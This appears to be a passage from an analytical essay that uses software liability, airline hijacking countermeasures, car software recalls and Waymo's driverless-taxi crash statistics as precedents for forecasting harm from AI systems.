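Finally, a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. In March 2017 the volunteers behind Apache Struts, a free component for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and in May attackers began using the flaw to steal the records of about 147 million people. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk to anyone slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Companies have reasons to wait, since an update can break other systems, as CrowdStrike's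 did. Most users of commercial software face no equivalent of an airworthiness directive, so they can wait as long as they like.

### Why the market doesn't reward security

Anderson's main argument was that insecure software is largely a problem of incentives. Many software markets have a single winner because a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, customers find it costly to switch, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. A company in such a market has to get its product out first and win over the developers who will write add-ons for it. Security measures delay the launch and make those developers' work harder, so it is rational to release a flawed product early and repair it after winning the market.

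Customers could prevent this if they refused to buy insecure products, but they can't easily tell which products those are. Anderson borrowed this argument from the economist George Akerlof, whose *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad used cars can drive out good ones. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a secure program and $60 for an insecure one. The secure program costs $85 to produce and the insecure one $50. If buyers can't tell them apart and think that half of the programs are secure, they will pay no more than the average, $80. Makers of secure programs then lose $5 on every copy and leave the market. Once buyers notice, they will pay only $60, and only insecure programs remain. Buyers and makers of secure programs would both have been better off trading at, say, $90.

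Airline passengers can't judge safety either, as Savage pointed out, yet flying became safe. So the lemons problem alone can't explain the software record. Aviation had certification, whereas most commercial software has had no minimum standard to meet before sale.

Nor do vendors bear most of the cost of a breach. The law could shift that cost back to them, but it mostly hasn't.

### Why software companies rarely pay

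If a flaw in an accounting program lets criminals into a small company's network and the company loses a week's sales, its first obstacle in suing the vendor is the licence. Software licences typically disclaim any promise that the program will work and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence's limit on damages after a bug in bidding software led the construction company M. A. Mortenson to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The vendor had already given some other customers a corrected version.

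The company might then try tort law, which can require people to pay for harm they cause even without a contract. Under the economic loss rule, however, courts generally reject tort claims for purely financial losses, meaning those not caused by an injury or by damage to other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*, a 1986 case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can protect themselves against a disappointing product by negotiating a warranty or buying insurance, so courts should leave such losses to contract law. That leaves our small company with its licence, under which the vendor owes almost nothing. The rule doesn't protect aircraft manufacturers in the same way, because a plane crash kills people and destroys property.

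Even without these obstacles, the company would have to prove that the flaw caused its loss. The criminals may have erased their tracks, and the vendor holds the source code. The vendor can plausibly argue that the criminals used a stolen password, since stolen or misused accounts featured in 43–60% of the incidents that the Cyentia Institute could classify. It can also blame the customer for installing a fix late, or argue that the criminals are responsible because they chose to attack.

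Victims of data theft usually have no contract with the software vendor and tend to sue the organisation that held their data. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million over a data breach. Such payments give companies that hold data a reason to install security updates, but give software vendors little reason to ship fewer flaws.

Contractual limits on liability don't always protect a software vendor, because they often don't cover gross negligence. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue several claims against CrowdStrike, including gross negligence. Delta puts its losses from the CrowdStrike update at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers have argued that the contract caps what the company owes at less than $10 million.

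More liability might have made software safer. The evidence from aviation is discouraging, but Polinsky and Shavell expected liability to do more for products that lack strong regulation and informed customers, and software lacks both. Anderson's example of cash machines also suggests that liability helps. When customers disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to refund them unless the bank could prove them wrong, while British banks could usually put the burden of proof on the customer. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security. But this compares only two countries, which also differed in other ways. No country has yet held software vendors broadly liable, so the idea hasn't been tested directly.

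### New rules in Europe, few in the United States

The European Union has started to close the gap with two laws. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that connects to a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must file similar reports for severe security incidents.

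From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements start, manufacturers must assess a product's risks before selling it, must not sell it with known exploitable flaws, and must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act is still much weaker than aircraft certification, because manufacturers can assess most products themselves. It also leaves out most standalone online services and volunteers' free software, along with cars and medical devices, which have their own safety rules.

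The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software. This includes AI systems and programs that run online, but not free software developed outside a business. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

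The directive removes some of the obstacles that the small accounting customer faced. Licence terms can't exclude this liability. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, so the directive wouldn't help that customer. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses still don't count. Most of the losses in the Cyentia Institute's data fell on organisations, so the directive wouldn't cover them either.

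The United States has no equivalent of either law. In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed legislation that would stop powerful software companies from disclaiming liability by contract and would protect companies that followed secure development practices, but Congress did not pass it. The government also required vendors to sign statements about how they developed the software they sold to federal agencies. The Trump administration dropped that government-wide requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to ask for. Lawsuits therefore still depend mostly on state contract and tort law, and the current suits against AI companies will test how far those rules apply to AI.

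If Europe's laws work, software harm should start to fall faster there than in the United States. The comparison will be difficult because most vendors sell the same product in both places. Compulsory reporting will also reveal more exploited flaws to the authorities, so the recorded number could rise even if fewer flaws are being exploited.

### Did software harm really fail to decline?

The rising counts don't show that using software became more dangerous, because people also use far more of it. Jardine (2015) made this objection in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* and tested it by dividing measures of cybercrime from 2008 to 2014 by measures of the internet's size, such as users, websites and traffic. New vulnerabilities rose by 18%, from 5,562 to 6,549 a year, but fell from 3.56 to 2.24 per million internet users. That is a b of about 0.74 in the learning-curve formula, which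 means the rate improved too slowly to bring the count down. The number of computers that criminals had hijacked to send spam or attack websites fell from 9.4 million to 1.9 million, so both the count and the rate improved.

Jardine made 13 such comparisons. In six, the count got worse while the rate got better. In another six both improved, and in one both got worse. He stresses that the rate looked better than the count every time, but this was inevitable because he divided by measures of the internet's size, all of which were growing. The important question is whether the rates fell, and the answer depends heavily on his choices.

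Flaws in web browsers fell by 16% per Google search, but Jardine's figures also imply that they rose by 47% per internet user. The attacks from websites that Kaspersky, a security company, counted rose about 32-fold per internet user between 2008 and 2014. Jardine acknowledges this rise but lists the attacks among the improving measures because the rate fell after 2012.

His six cost comparisons are the least convincing. He divides the average cost of a breach, or of one stolen record, by the size of the internet economy, without accounting for the number of breaches. The cost data also exclude breaches of more than 100,000 records.

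Excluding the largest breaches matters because they may account for much of the total harm. The security researcher Dan Geer made this point in a reply, published in 2015 as a column for USENIX, a computing association. He agreed that counts mislead and that security statistics need a denominator, but he thought the severity of cyber incidents follows a power law, in which a few huge events make up much of the total. If the exponent of such a distribution is between 2 and 3, it has a finite average but infinite variance, so even a long run of data can give a poor estimate of the average. Security can then seem to improve for years before a year that is worse than any before it.

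Geer's example was the Nimda worm, which spread across the internet in September 2001 and left a back door in the computers it infected. An older virus that made modems repeatedly dial the American emergency number was still available online. Geer argued that sending this virus through Nimda's back doors could have blocked emergency calls across the country. Nobody thought of doing this, so the danger never appeared in the statistics. The example shows that a record of little harm can hide a large risk, though it can't be used to estimate how large the risk was.

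Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, later conceded that many trends still get worse after proper normalisation, but suggested that Simpson's paradox could explain it. In this statistical effect, every group improves while the total gets worse, because the worst group grows fastest. Suppose hackers break into 2% of 900 computers and 20% of 100 cheap internet-connected gadgets, which is 3.8% of all devices. A few years later the rates have fallen to 1% and 15%, but there are now 1,000 of each, so the overall rate has risen to 8%.

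His evidence came from simulated data, so it shows only that this could happen. Even if it did happen, the extra break-ins would be real. Someone who wants to know whether a given product is improving should look at each group, but a forecast of total harm has to include the spread into less secure products. Jardine (2018), in *Mind the denominator*, also warned that normalisation "cannot make bad measures good".

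Later data are better. The Cyentia Institute estimated the risk for each firm, and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a sample of people in England and Wales whether they have been victims of crime, so its estimates don't rely on what people report to the police. Its computer misuse category covers viruses and unauthorised access to personal information.

| Measure | Start | Latest |
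|---|---|---|
| Typical firm's chance of an incident in a year | 2.5% (2008) | 9.3% (2024) |
| Median loss as a share of the firm's revenue | 0.08% (2008) | 0.65% (2024) |
| Computer misuse against individuals, England and Wales | 1.8 million (year to March 2017) | 817,000 (year to June 2026) |

The rate itself therefore rose for firms. Part of the rise must come from laws that force companies to disclose breaches, since the Cyentia data include only incidents that became public. Disclosure probably doesn't explain all of it, because the median loss rose roughly fifteenfold, and incidents made public only by these laws would probably be minor and lower the median. But for firms with more than $100 billion in revenue, the chance of an incident fell by a third or a half, depending on which of the study's two figures is right. In retail, typical losses fell by about 98%, and Cyentia suspects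 that the card industry's security rules and chip cards helped.

A firm in 2024 also did far more online than a firm in 2008, so its risk per transaction may have fallen, but nobody has the data to check. Internet traffic had already grown sixfold by 2014 in Jardine's figures, and dividing incidents by traffic would show an improvement. But much of that traffic is video, which adds very little risk for its volume.

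Computer misuse against individuals fell by 54% in about nine years, while people spent more time online. This decline is consistent with a b above 1 and is the best evidence against the idea that harm from software always grows. The estimates vary widely from year to year. They fell by 32% in the year to March 2025, to 692,000 (ONS), and rose by 23% in the latest year. But surveys elsewhere in Europe found most kinds of cybercrime stable or rising, although hacking fell in the Netherlands (BioMed Central).

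Phones and browsers that update themselves may explain some of the British decline, since they prevent late repairs. Some criminals may also have found it easier to deceive people than to break into their devices. The ONS counted 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, more than five times the number of computer misuse incidents, and fraud has increased since 2017. Other criminals may have turned from individuals to companies, which can pay larger ransoms. If criminals made either change, the decline in computer misuse would overstate how much total harm fell.

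## Aircraft hijacking: a safety record with an adversary

Many security specialists think software stayed unsafe while aircraft became safe because software has attackers. Ross Haleliuk makes a recent version of this argument in Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*. Safety work deals with harm that nobody intends. The physics stays the same, so a fix such as the seatbelt keeps working and doesn't create a new kind of crash. Security work deals with people who look for a way round each fix, so a new control often leads them to a new method. Standard equipment can make security worse, because attackers who find one flaw in a popular network device can break into thousands of companies that use it.

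Haleliuk starts from a remark by Dug Song, founder of the security company Duo, that a plane crashes the same way only once or twice while companies suffer the same breach again and again. The remark fits the argument badly, because attackers who keep succeeding with one method haven't needed to adapt. In cases like Equifax, the defenders had a fix and didn't install it, so slow repair may explain some of the software breaches that people blame on clever adversaries.

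Aviation is a test of the argument because it has had adversaries since the 1960s. If adversaries prevent lasting improvement in safety, hijacking should have stayed common, or hijackers should have found other ways to do as much damage.

### The hijacking wave and passenger screening

The first hijacking of an American airliner was in May 1961, when a flight from Miami to Key West was diverted to Cuba. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts seven more American cases up to 1967, including failed attempts, and then 124 from 1968 to 1972. There were 305 worldwide in those five years, with 46 deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. At first, most American hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba. In November 1971, a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared.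 Seventeen people tried something similar, and all failed.

US airlines resisted screening, and Koerner writes in *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013) that in 1969 they had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers. From 1970 they checked only passengers who matched a profile of past hijackers. On 5 January 1973 the government made them search every passenger and carry-on bag. The United States had one hijacking that year and ten more by September 1976.

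Landes fitted a model to the hijackings before 1973, using the chances of arrest and prison and the length of sentences. The model implied that there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by September 1976 if passengers had not been screened and the risk of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger, which came to between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking it prevented, in 1974 dollars.

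Landes found evidence that hijacking wasn't just a craze that ended by itself. If the timing of American arrests and sentences had merely happened to match a worldwide craze, they should also have predicted hijackings in other countries, but they didn't. Using his model, he estimates that halving the craze in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15–19%, while raising the chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55–63%.

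It is much harder to credit any single measure. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) lists six major policies that took effect between October 1970 and February 1973. Within about a month of the introduction of metal detectors, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the FAA required police at every checkpoint. The study's estimates imply that the rate of new attempts was about 80% lower for flights from American airports and 48% lower elsewhere after this group of measures, with other factors held constant.

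Some hijackers adapted. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) notes that attackers switched to plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid, which metal detectors can't find. The United States had 20 hijackings in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Worldwide, hijackings continued at roughly 20 to 40 a year until 2001, down from about 60 a year in the peak period.

### Did attackers move to other targets?

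The best-known evidence that they did comes from Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. They modelled several kinds of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, to see whether one kind rose when another fell. In Sandler's later summary, metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but more diplomats and soldiers were assassinated outside the compounds.

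CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, describes a review of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about six per period and other attacks rose by about seven, with no statistically significant change in the total number of attacks. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not really independent.

There is good reason to doubt that so many hijackers switched. Sandler counts more than 16 hijackings a quarter before 1973, which is about as many as the whole world had for any motive. Yet Dugan and colleagues classed only 123 of 826 hijackings between 1947 and 1985 as terrorist, and only five of those began in the United States. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba is unlikely to turn to assassination because airports have installed metal detectors. Terrorist groups were also growing in the 1970s,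 and that growth can easily look like substitution when attacks before and after 1973 are compared. Substitution is more believable for the organised political groups, which still had a cause to pursue by other means.

Those groups may also have been harder to deter. Dugan and colleagues' estimates imply that the 1973 measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings by about 63% and terrorist ones by about 47%. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but with so few terrorist cases, the difference between the two could easily be chance.

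*Airport attacks* (Duchesneau and Langlois, 2017) argues that protecting aircraft moved the risk to airport terminals. RAND's *The Response to Every Terrorist Attack Cannot Be Another Checkpoint* (2016) points out that check-in and baggage areas remain open to everyone. But the counts in *Airport attacks* give limited support to its argument. Terrorists attacked airports ten times or fewer in almost every year from 1970 to 2016, with no clear rise as aircraft became harder to attack. The 232 attacks killed 468 people, about two per attack. The deadliest year was 2016, when attacks in Brussels and Istanbul killed 60.

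Attackers could also have responded by using more force against the protected targets. The criminologists Henda Hsu and David McDowall looked for this in attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), they found that the attacks did not become deadlier.

Even if every deterred hijacker switched to attacks elsewhere, airline passengers would be safer, though the public as a whole would not. A forecast about AI has to make the same distinction. If a criminal gives up on one company's chatbot and uses a rival's, the first company's record improves but total harm from AI doesn't fall.

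### Bombs, suicide attacks and the locked door

Screening passengers works only against attackers who board. In 1985 a bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 over the Atlantic, killing 329 people. In 1988 another destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270. Both bombs were in checked suitcases whose owners were not on the aircraft. Bombers had attacked airliners long before 1973, so screening didn't create this threat, but it did little to stop it. Bombing is also far deadlier than ordinary hijacking. Between 1931 and 2016, Duchesneau and Langlois count 174 acts of sabotage with 2,829 deaths, and 1,308 hijackings, excluding suicide missions, with 814 deaths. Governments responded by requiring airlines to match bags to passengers and, later, to screen every checked bag.

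The hijackers of 11 September 2001 took advantage of what crews had learned from earlier hijackings. Most earlier hijackers wanted to land somewhere, so crews generally cooperated to keep everyone alive, and American policy was not to resist those who demanded to go to Cuba. Cooperating was useless against hijackers who meant to crash the aircraft, and the threat of prison didn't deter them. There were only 11 hijackings worldwide in 2001, which was low by past standards, but the attacks on 11 September killed 2,996 people. A forecaster tracking the number of hijackings would have had no warning. Passengers on the fourth aircraft heard about the other three by phone and fought back, and the aircraft crashed in a field.

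Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots keep locked, and governments tightened screening. Hijacking almost disappeared. Recommend's *In 2023 airline hijackings are more fiction than fact* (2023) reports five or fewer a year since 2009, and none in several of those years. The doors probably helped, and so did passengers who no longer expected to survive by cooperating, but nobody can separate the two effects.

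On 24 March 2015, after the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crew outside a locked cockpit door can enter an emergency code in case both pilots fall ill, but a switch in the cockpit overrides the code because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal it. The door's designers had to give final control to either the people inside or the people outside, and they chose those inside. After the crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, though they later relaxed this.

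The Germanwings crash partly supports Haleliuk, since a security measure did create a new way to cause a crash. But the cockpit doors would have to enable many such crashes to cancel out their benefit, and very few have happened.

### What the accident statistics leave out

Boeing does not count any of these attacks. Its definition of an accident excludes "hostile action, including sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action". It also excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or on others, which rules out Germanwings. Some of the excluded events were among the worst in aviation history:

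| Year | Event | Deaths, including on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Bomb on Air India 182 | 329 |
| 1988 | Bomb on Pan Am 103 | 270 |
| 2001 | September 11 attacks | 2,996 |
| 2014 | Missile hits Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine | 298 |
| 2015 | Germanwings co-pilot crashes aircraft | 150 |
| 2015 | Bomb on Metrojet 9268 over Egypt | 224 |
| 2020 | Iranian missiles hit Ukraine International 752 | 176 |

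The three events of 2014 and 2015 killed 672 people within sixteen months. Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board in the decade from 2016 to 2025. Duchesneau and Langlois count 9,508 deaths from attacks on aviation between 1931 and 2016, nearly a third as many as the 30,434 deaths on board that Boeing counts in accidents since 1959. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the attack figure includes people on the ground.

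The usual aviation base rate therefore covers only unintended failures. A forecaster should apply it to AI failures such as a medical chatbot's mistakes, but not to criminals' misuse of the same chatbot. Including attacks makes flying look more dangerous, but the MIT estimates include them and still show the risk falling steeply.

### Why hijackers were easier to stop than hackers

Hijackings fell from about 60 a year to five or fewer while flying grew enormously, so b in the learning-curve formula was above 1. But experience alone would not have produced the biggest falls, which followed the new rules of 1973 and 2001. An adaptive adversary therefore doesn't rule out the kind of improvement that aviation achieved, although hijackers faced obstacles that most people who attack software don't.

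First, hijackers had to board through a small number of doors. Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that protecting targets makes sense only in limited cases, because the number of possible targets is essentially unlimited and attackers can pick another. Airliners are probably one of those cases, since everyone who boards can go through a checkpoint. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can similarly inspect every request, and it can change its safeguards for all users on the same day, which sellers of installed software usually can't. But a checkpoint for users doesn't cover prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the user. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy without a checkpoint.

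A hijacker also had to be on the aircraft, which made arrest likely. Police caught every American hijacker from 1973 to 1976, compared with 15% in 1968. Hijackers also lost their main refuge when Cuba made hijacking a crime in 1970, after which the estimated chance of successfully diverting a flight there fell from 86% to 50%. Remote attackers can work from countries that won't hand them over, and tougher laws do little about that. Sandler reports that two American anti-terrorism laws of 1984 had no measurable effect on attacks against American targets, partly because most of those attacks happened abroad. AI companies can ban accounts, but a banned user can often open another.

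The largest difference between hijacking an aircraft and attacking software or an AI model is probably what happens to an attacker who fails. Few failed hijackers got a second try. Those convicted in 1972–1974 were sentenced to almost 30 years in prison on average, and more than a tenth of hijackers from late 1971 onwards died in the attempt. The Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough* models a terrorist group's chance of a successful hijacking today as about 1 in 150. If the group could try 500 times without being punished or killed, and each attempt were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (149/150)^500, or about 96%. People attacking software or an AI model can often make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, so a defence that would be excellent at an airport could be nearly worthless against them.

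An AI company can limit repeated attempts by detecting failed ones and suspending the user. Attempts that resemble each other will also succeed less often than calculated. Hijacking is therefore a reasonable precedent for misuse of a hosted model by customers whom the company can identify and exclude. The software record is a better starting point for prompt injection and for misuse of models that anyone can download.

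## Cars: software recalls and driverless taxis

Cars belong to both the software record and the record of engineered systems. Software now controls a car's brakes, steering and cameras, and manufacturers keep changing it after the sale, but unlike most software vendors, they answer to a safety regulator. Driverless taxis are even more useful to a forecaster because they are AI systems whose operators must report their crashes, and the largest operator publishes its mileage.

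### How a recall works

American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards and can sell it without a regulator's approval, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does most of its work once cars are on the road. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must say how many vehicles have the defect, what it learned and when, and how it will fix the problem. It must then notify owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall, though manufacturers nearly always agree to one first.

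A recall obliges the manufacturer to offer a repair but, unlike an airworthiness directive, doesn't oblige the owner to accept it. Owners leave roughly a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired. Over-the-air repair, in which the manufacturer sends new software through the car's internet connection, largely solves this problem and makes recalls much cheaper, since no mechanic has to work on the car.

### What a rising recall count means

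Software recalls were already common a decade ago. The market research company J.D. Power counted 189 in the five years or so before mid-2016, covering more than 13 million vehicles. Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars in February 2024 because the letters on some warning lights were too small, and about 1.85 million that July because the software might not detect an open bonnet. It fixed both problems with over-the-air updates. Totals of recalls or recalled vehicles don't measure how serious the defects were. The warning-light problem counts as one recall, just as failing brakes would, and it adds far more vehicles to the total than a brake defect in 10,000 cars.

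People also disagree about which recalls to count. Some recalls are for software faults, while others are for mechanical faults that a manufacturer can reduce with new software. For example, a petition now before NHTSA alleges that poor lubrication was wearing out a Ford engine, and that Ford responded with a software patch that made the engine idle faster.

The number of recalls could be rising because cars have more faults, because manufacturers find more of them, or because cheap repairs make companies more willing to recall. Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, about twice the previous one-year record for any manufacturer, and said that it was finding and fixing problems faster. It had good reason to do so because, in November 2024, it had agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, partly for recalling cars with faulty cameras too slowly. But the cars did have the faults, so better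 detection can't be the whole explanation.

Deaths per mile are a better guide to safety. Americans suffered about 5.5 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1966, when Congress created modern car safety regulation, and about 1.2 in 2024. Yearly deaths fell by more than a fifth even though mileage grew about 3.5-fold, which gives a b of about 1.2 in the learning-curve formula. But the improvement came before about 2010, mostly from changes such as seat belts, better roads and less drunk driving. The rate was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2010, although cars had far more software by then. That doesn't suggest software has made driving much safer or much more dangerous, but other changes, such as heavier vehicles and drivers looking at phones, could be hiding a smaller effect.

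Cheap repairs can also fail. In April 2024 NHTSA began checking whether an over-the-air recall of two million Teslas had worked, because updated cars were still crashing while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October and November 2026 it opened three more inquiries into whether recall repairs had worked. Two concern software, in Ford's rear-view cameras and Waymo's driverless taxis. The third concerns loose hardware in battery packs, so failed repairs are not limited to software.

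### The Jeep hack and the UN rules

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house about ten miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system, which accepted commands from other devices on the same mobile network. They rewrote the software on a chip that linked the entertainment system to the car's internal network, and sent commands to other components. On the highway they cut the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes.

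Three days after the journalist's article appeared, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It was the first car recall over a cybersecurity flaw. The researchers had warned the company months earlier. The company had published a fix the week before the recall, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. For the recall, the company mailed USB sticks to owners, and the mobile network blocked the route the researchers had used.

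The Jeep hack was a near miss. No criminal is known to have used the flaw, so it does not appear in the crash statistics. A mechanical defect in 1.4 million cars causes accidents one at a time, which gives the manufacturer some warning, but an attacker who could exploit this flaw could have disabled many cars on the same afternoon.

The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries adopted two regulations on car software in 2020. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks from a car's design until years after its sale, to watch for attacks, and to report to the authorities at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering, make sure that a failed update leaves the car safe, and check whether an update changes anything that the authorities approved. In the European Union, both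 regulations applied to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024.

The UN rules go further than most regulation of software, because a carmaker that doesn't comply can't sell the car. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than rework the car's ageing electronics. The United States has not adopted the UN rules and relies on voluntary guidance and recalls.

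It's hard to tell whether the rules have prevented attacks, since criminals hardly ever attacked moving cars before the rules existed. Most prefer to steal cars or extort money from companies. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, stopped the company's factories but didn't affect its customers' cars.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best exposure data for any widely used AI system. By March 2026 they had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark:

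| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance variation in the Waymo crash counts (3, 66 and 156, inferred from the published figures), but not for errors in the benchmark. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

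The Waymo counts come from crash reports that NHTSA requires from all driverless operators. The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimated mileage for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

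Waymo did the analysis itself, which makes some people suspicious. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that an operator often has the only data good enough for a proper comparison, and also has an interest in the result. They don't think this invalidates the result, but they want transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication. Waymo is fairly transparent. It has published its method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the list of crashes and check it against NHTSA's records.

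The reported reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 2.42 in the Los Angeles one, while Waymo's rates are 0.70 and 0.91. The reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ more than Waymo's. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the overall benchmark to about 2.66 and the reduction to about 73%. Waymo's rate is still well below the human rate in all of these comparisons, and the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use the correction.

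A harder test would compare Waymo with sober, attentive people in new cars. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It shows whether replacing today's average driver reduces crashes, which is probably the right question for public safety, but "safer than humans" can suggest that Waymo would also pass the harder test.

Some safety advocates also consider the data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't apply to freeways, which the benchmark excludes, or to cities with heavy snow.

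The data also can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Americans have about one road death per 80 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths in 220 million miles. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in outcomes this rare.

### Has Waymo improved with experience?

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has barely changed as its mileage has grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians after 56.7 million miles and 93% fewer after 270 million. For all injury crashes, it reported a reduction of 82% after both 170 million and 270 million miles. If the last 100 million miles had produced injury crashes at half the earlier rate, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%.

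The injury rate has therefore been roughly flat, with b close to zero. Waymo may have learned more than this suggests, because it was also expanding into new areas, and better driving can't prevent every crash that somebody else causes. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 73 of 156, involved one vehicle rear-ending another.

Total crashes can fall even as Waymo crashes rise. If the human crash rate is five times higher, each taxi trip that replaces one a person would have driven lowers the expected number of crashes. The learning-curve formula misses this reduction because it counts only the new technology's harm. Most other uses of AI lack a human benchmark good enough to show whether the AI adds harm or replaces a larger amount of it.

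### Faults that crash rates miss

Crash rates don't capture dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. The change interacted badly with an older feature that keeps them from blocking buses. According to the company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

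NHTSA opened an investigation that October, after a news report about one such car. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo eventually linked the fault to 12 traffic citations. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it didn't have to wait for other owners to act.

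But the repair doesn't seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after the update. At least one of them involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), though schools close for much of the summer.

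Something similar happened on freeways in April and May 2026, when 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zones and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated its cars in June and then resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, in which nobody was hurt.

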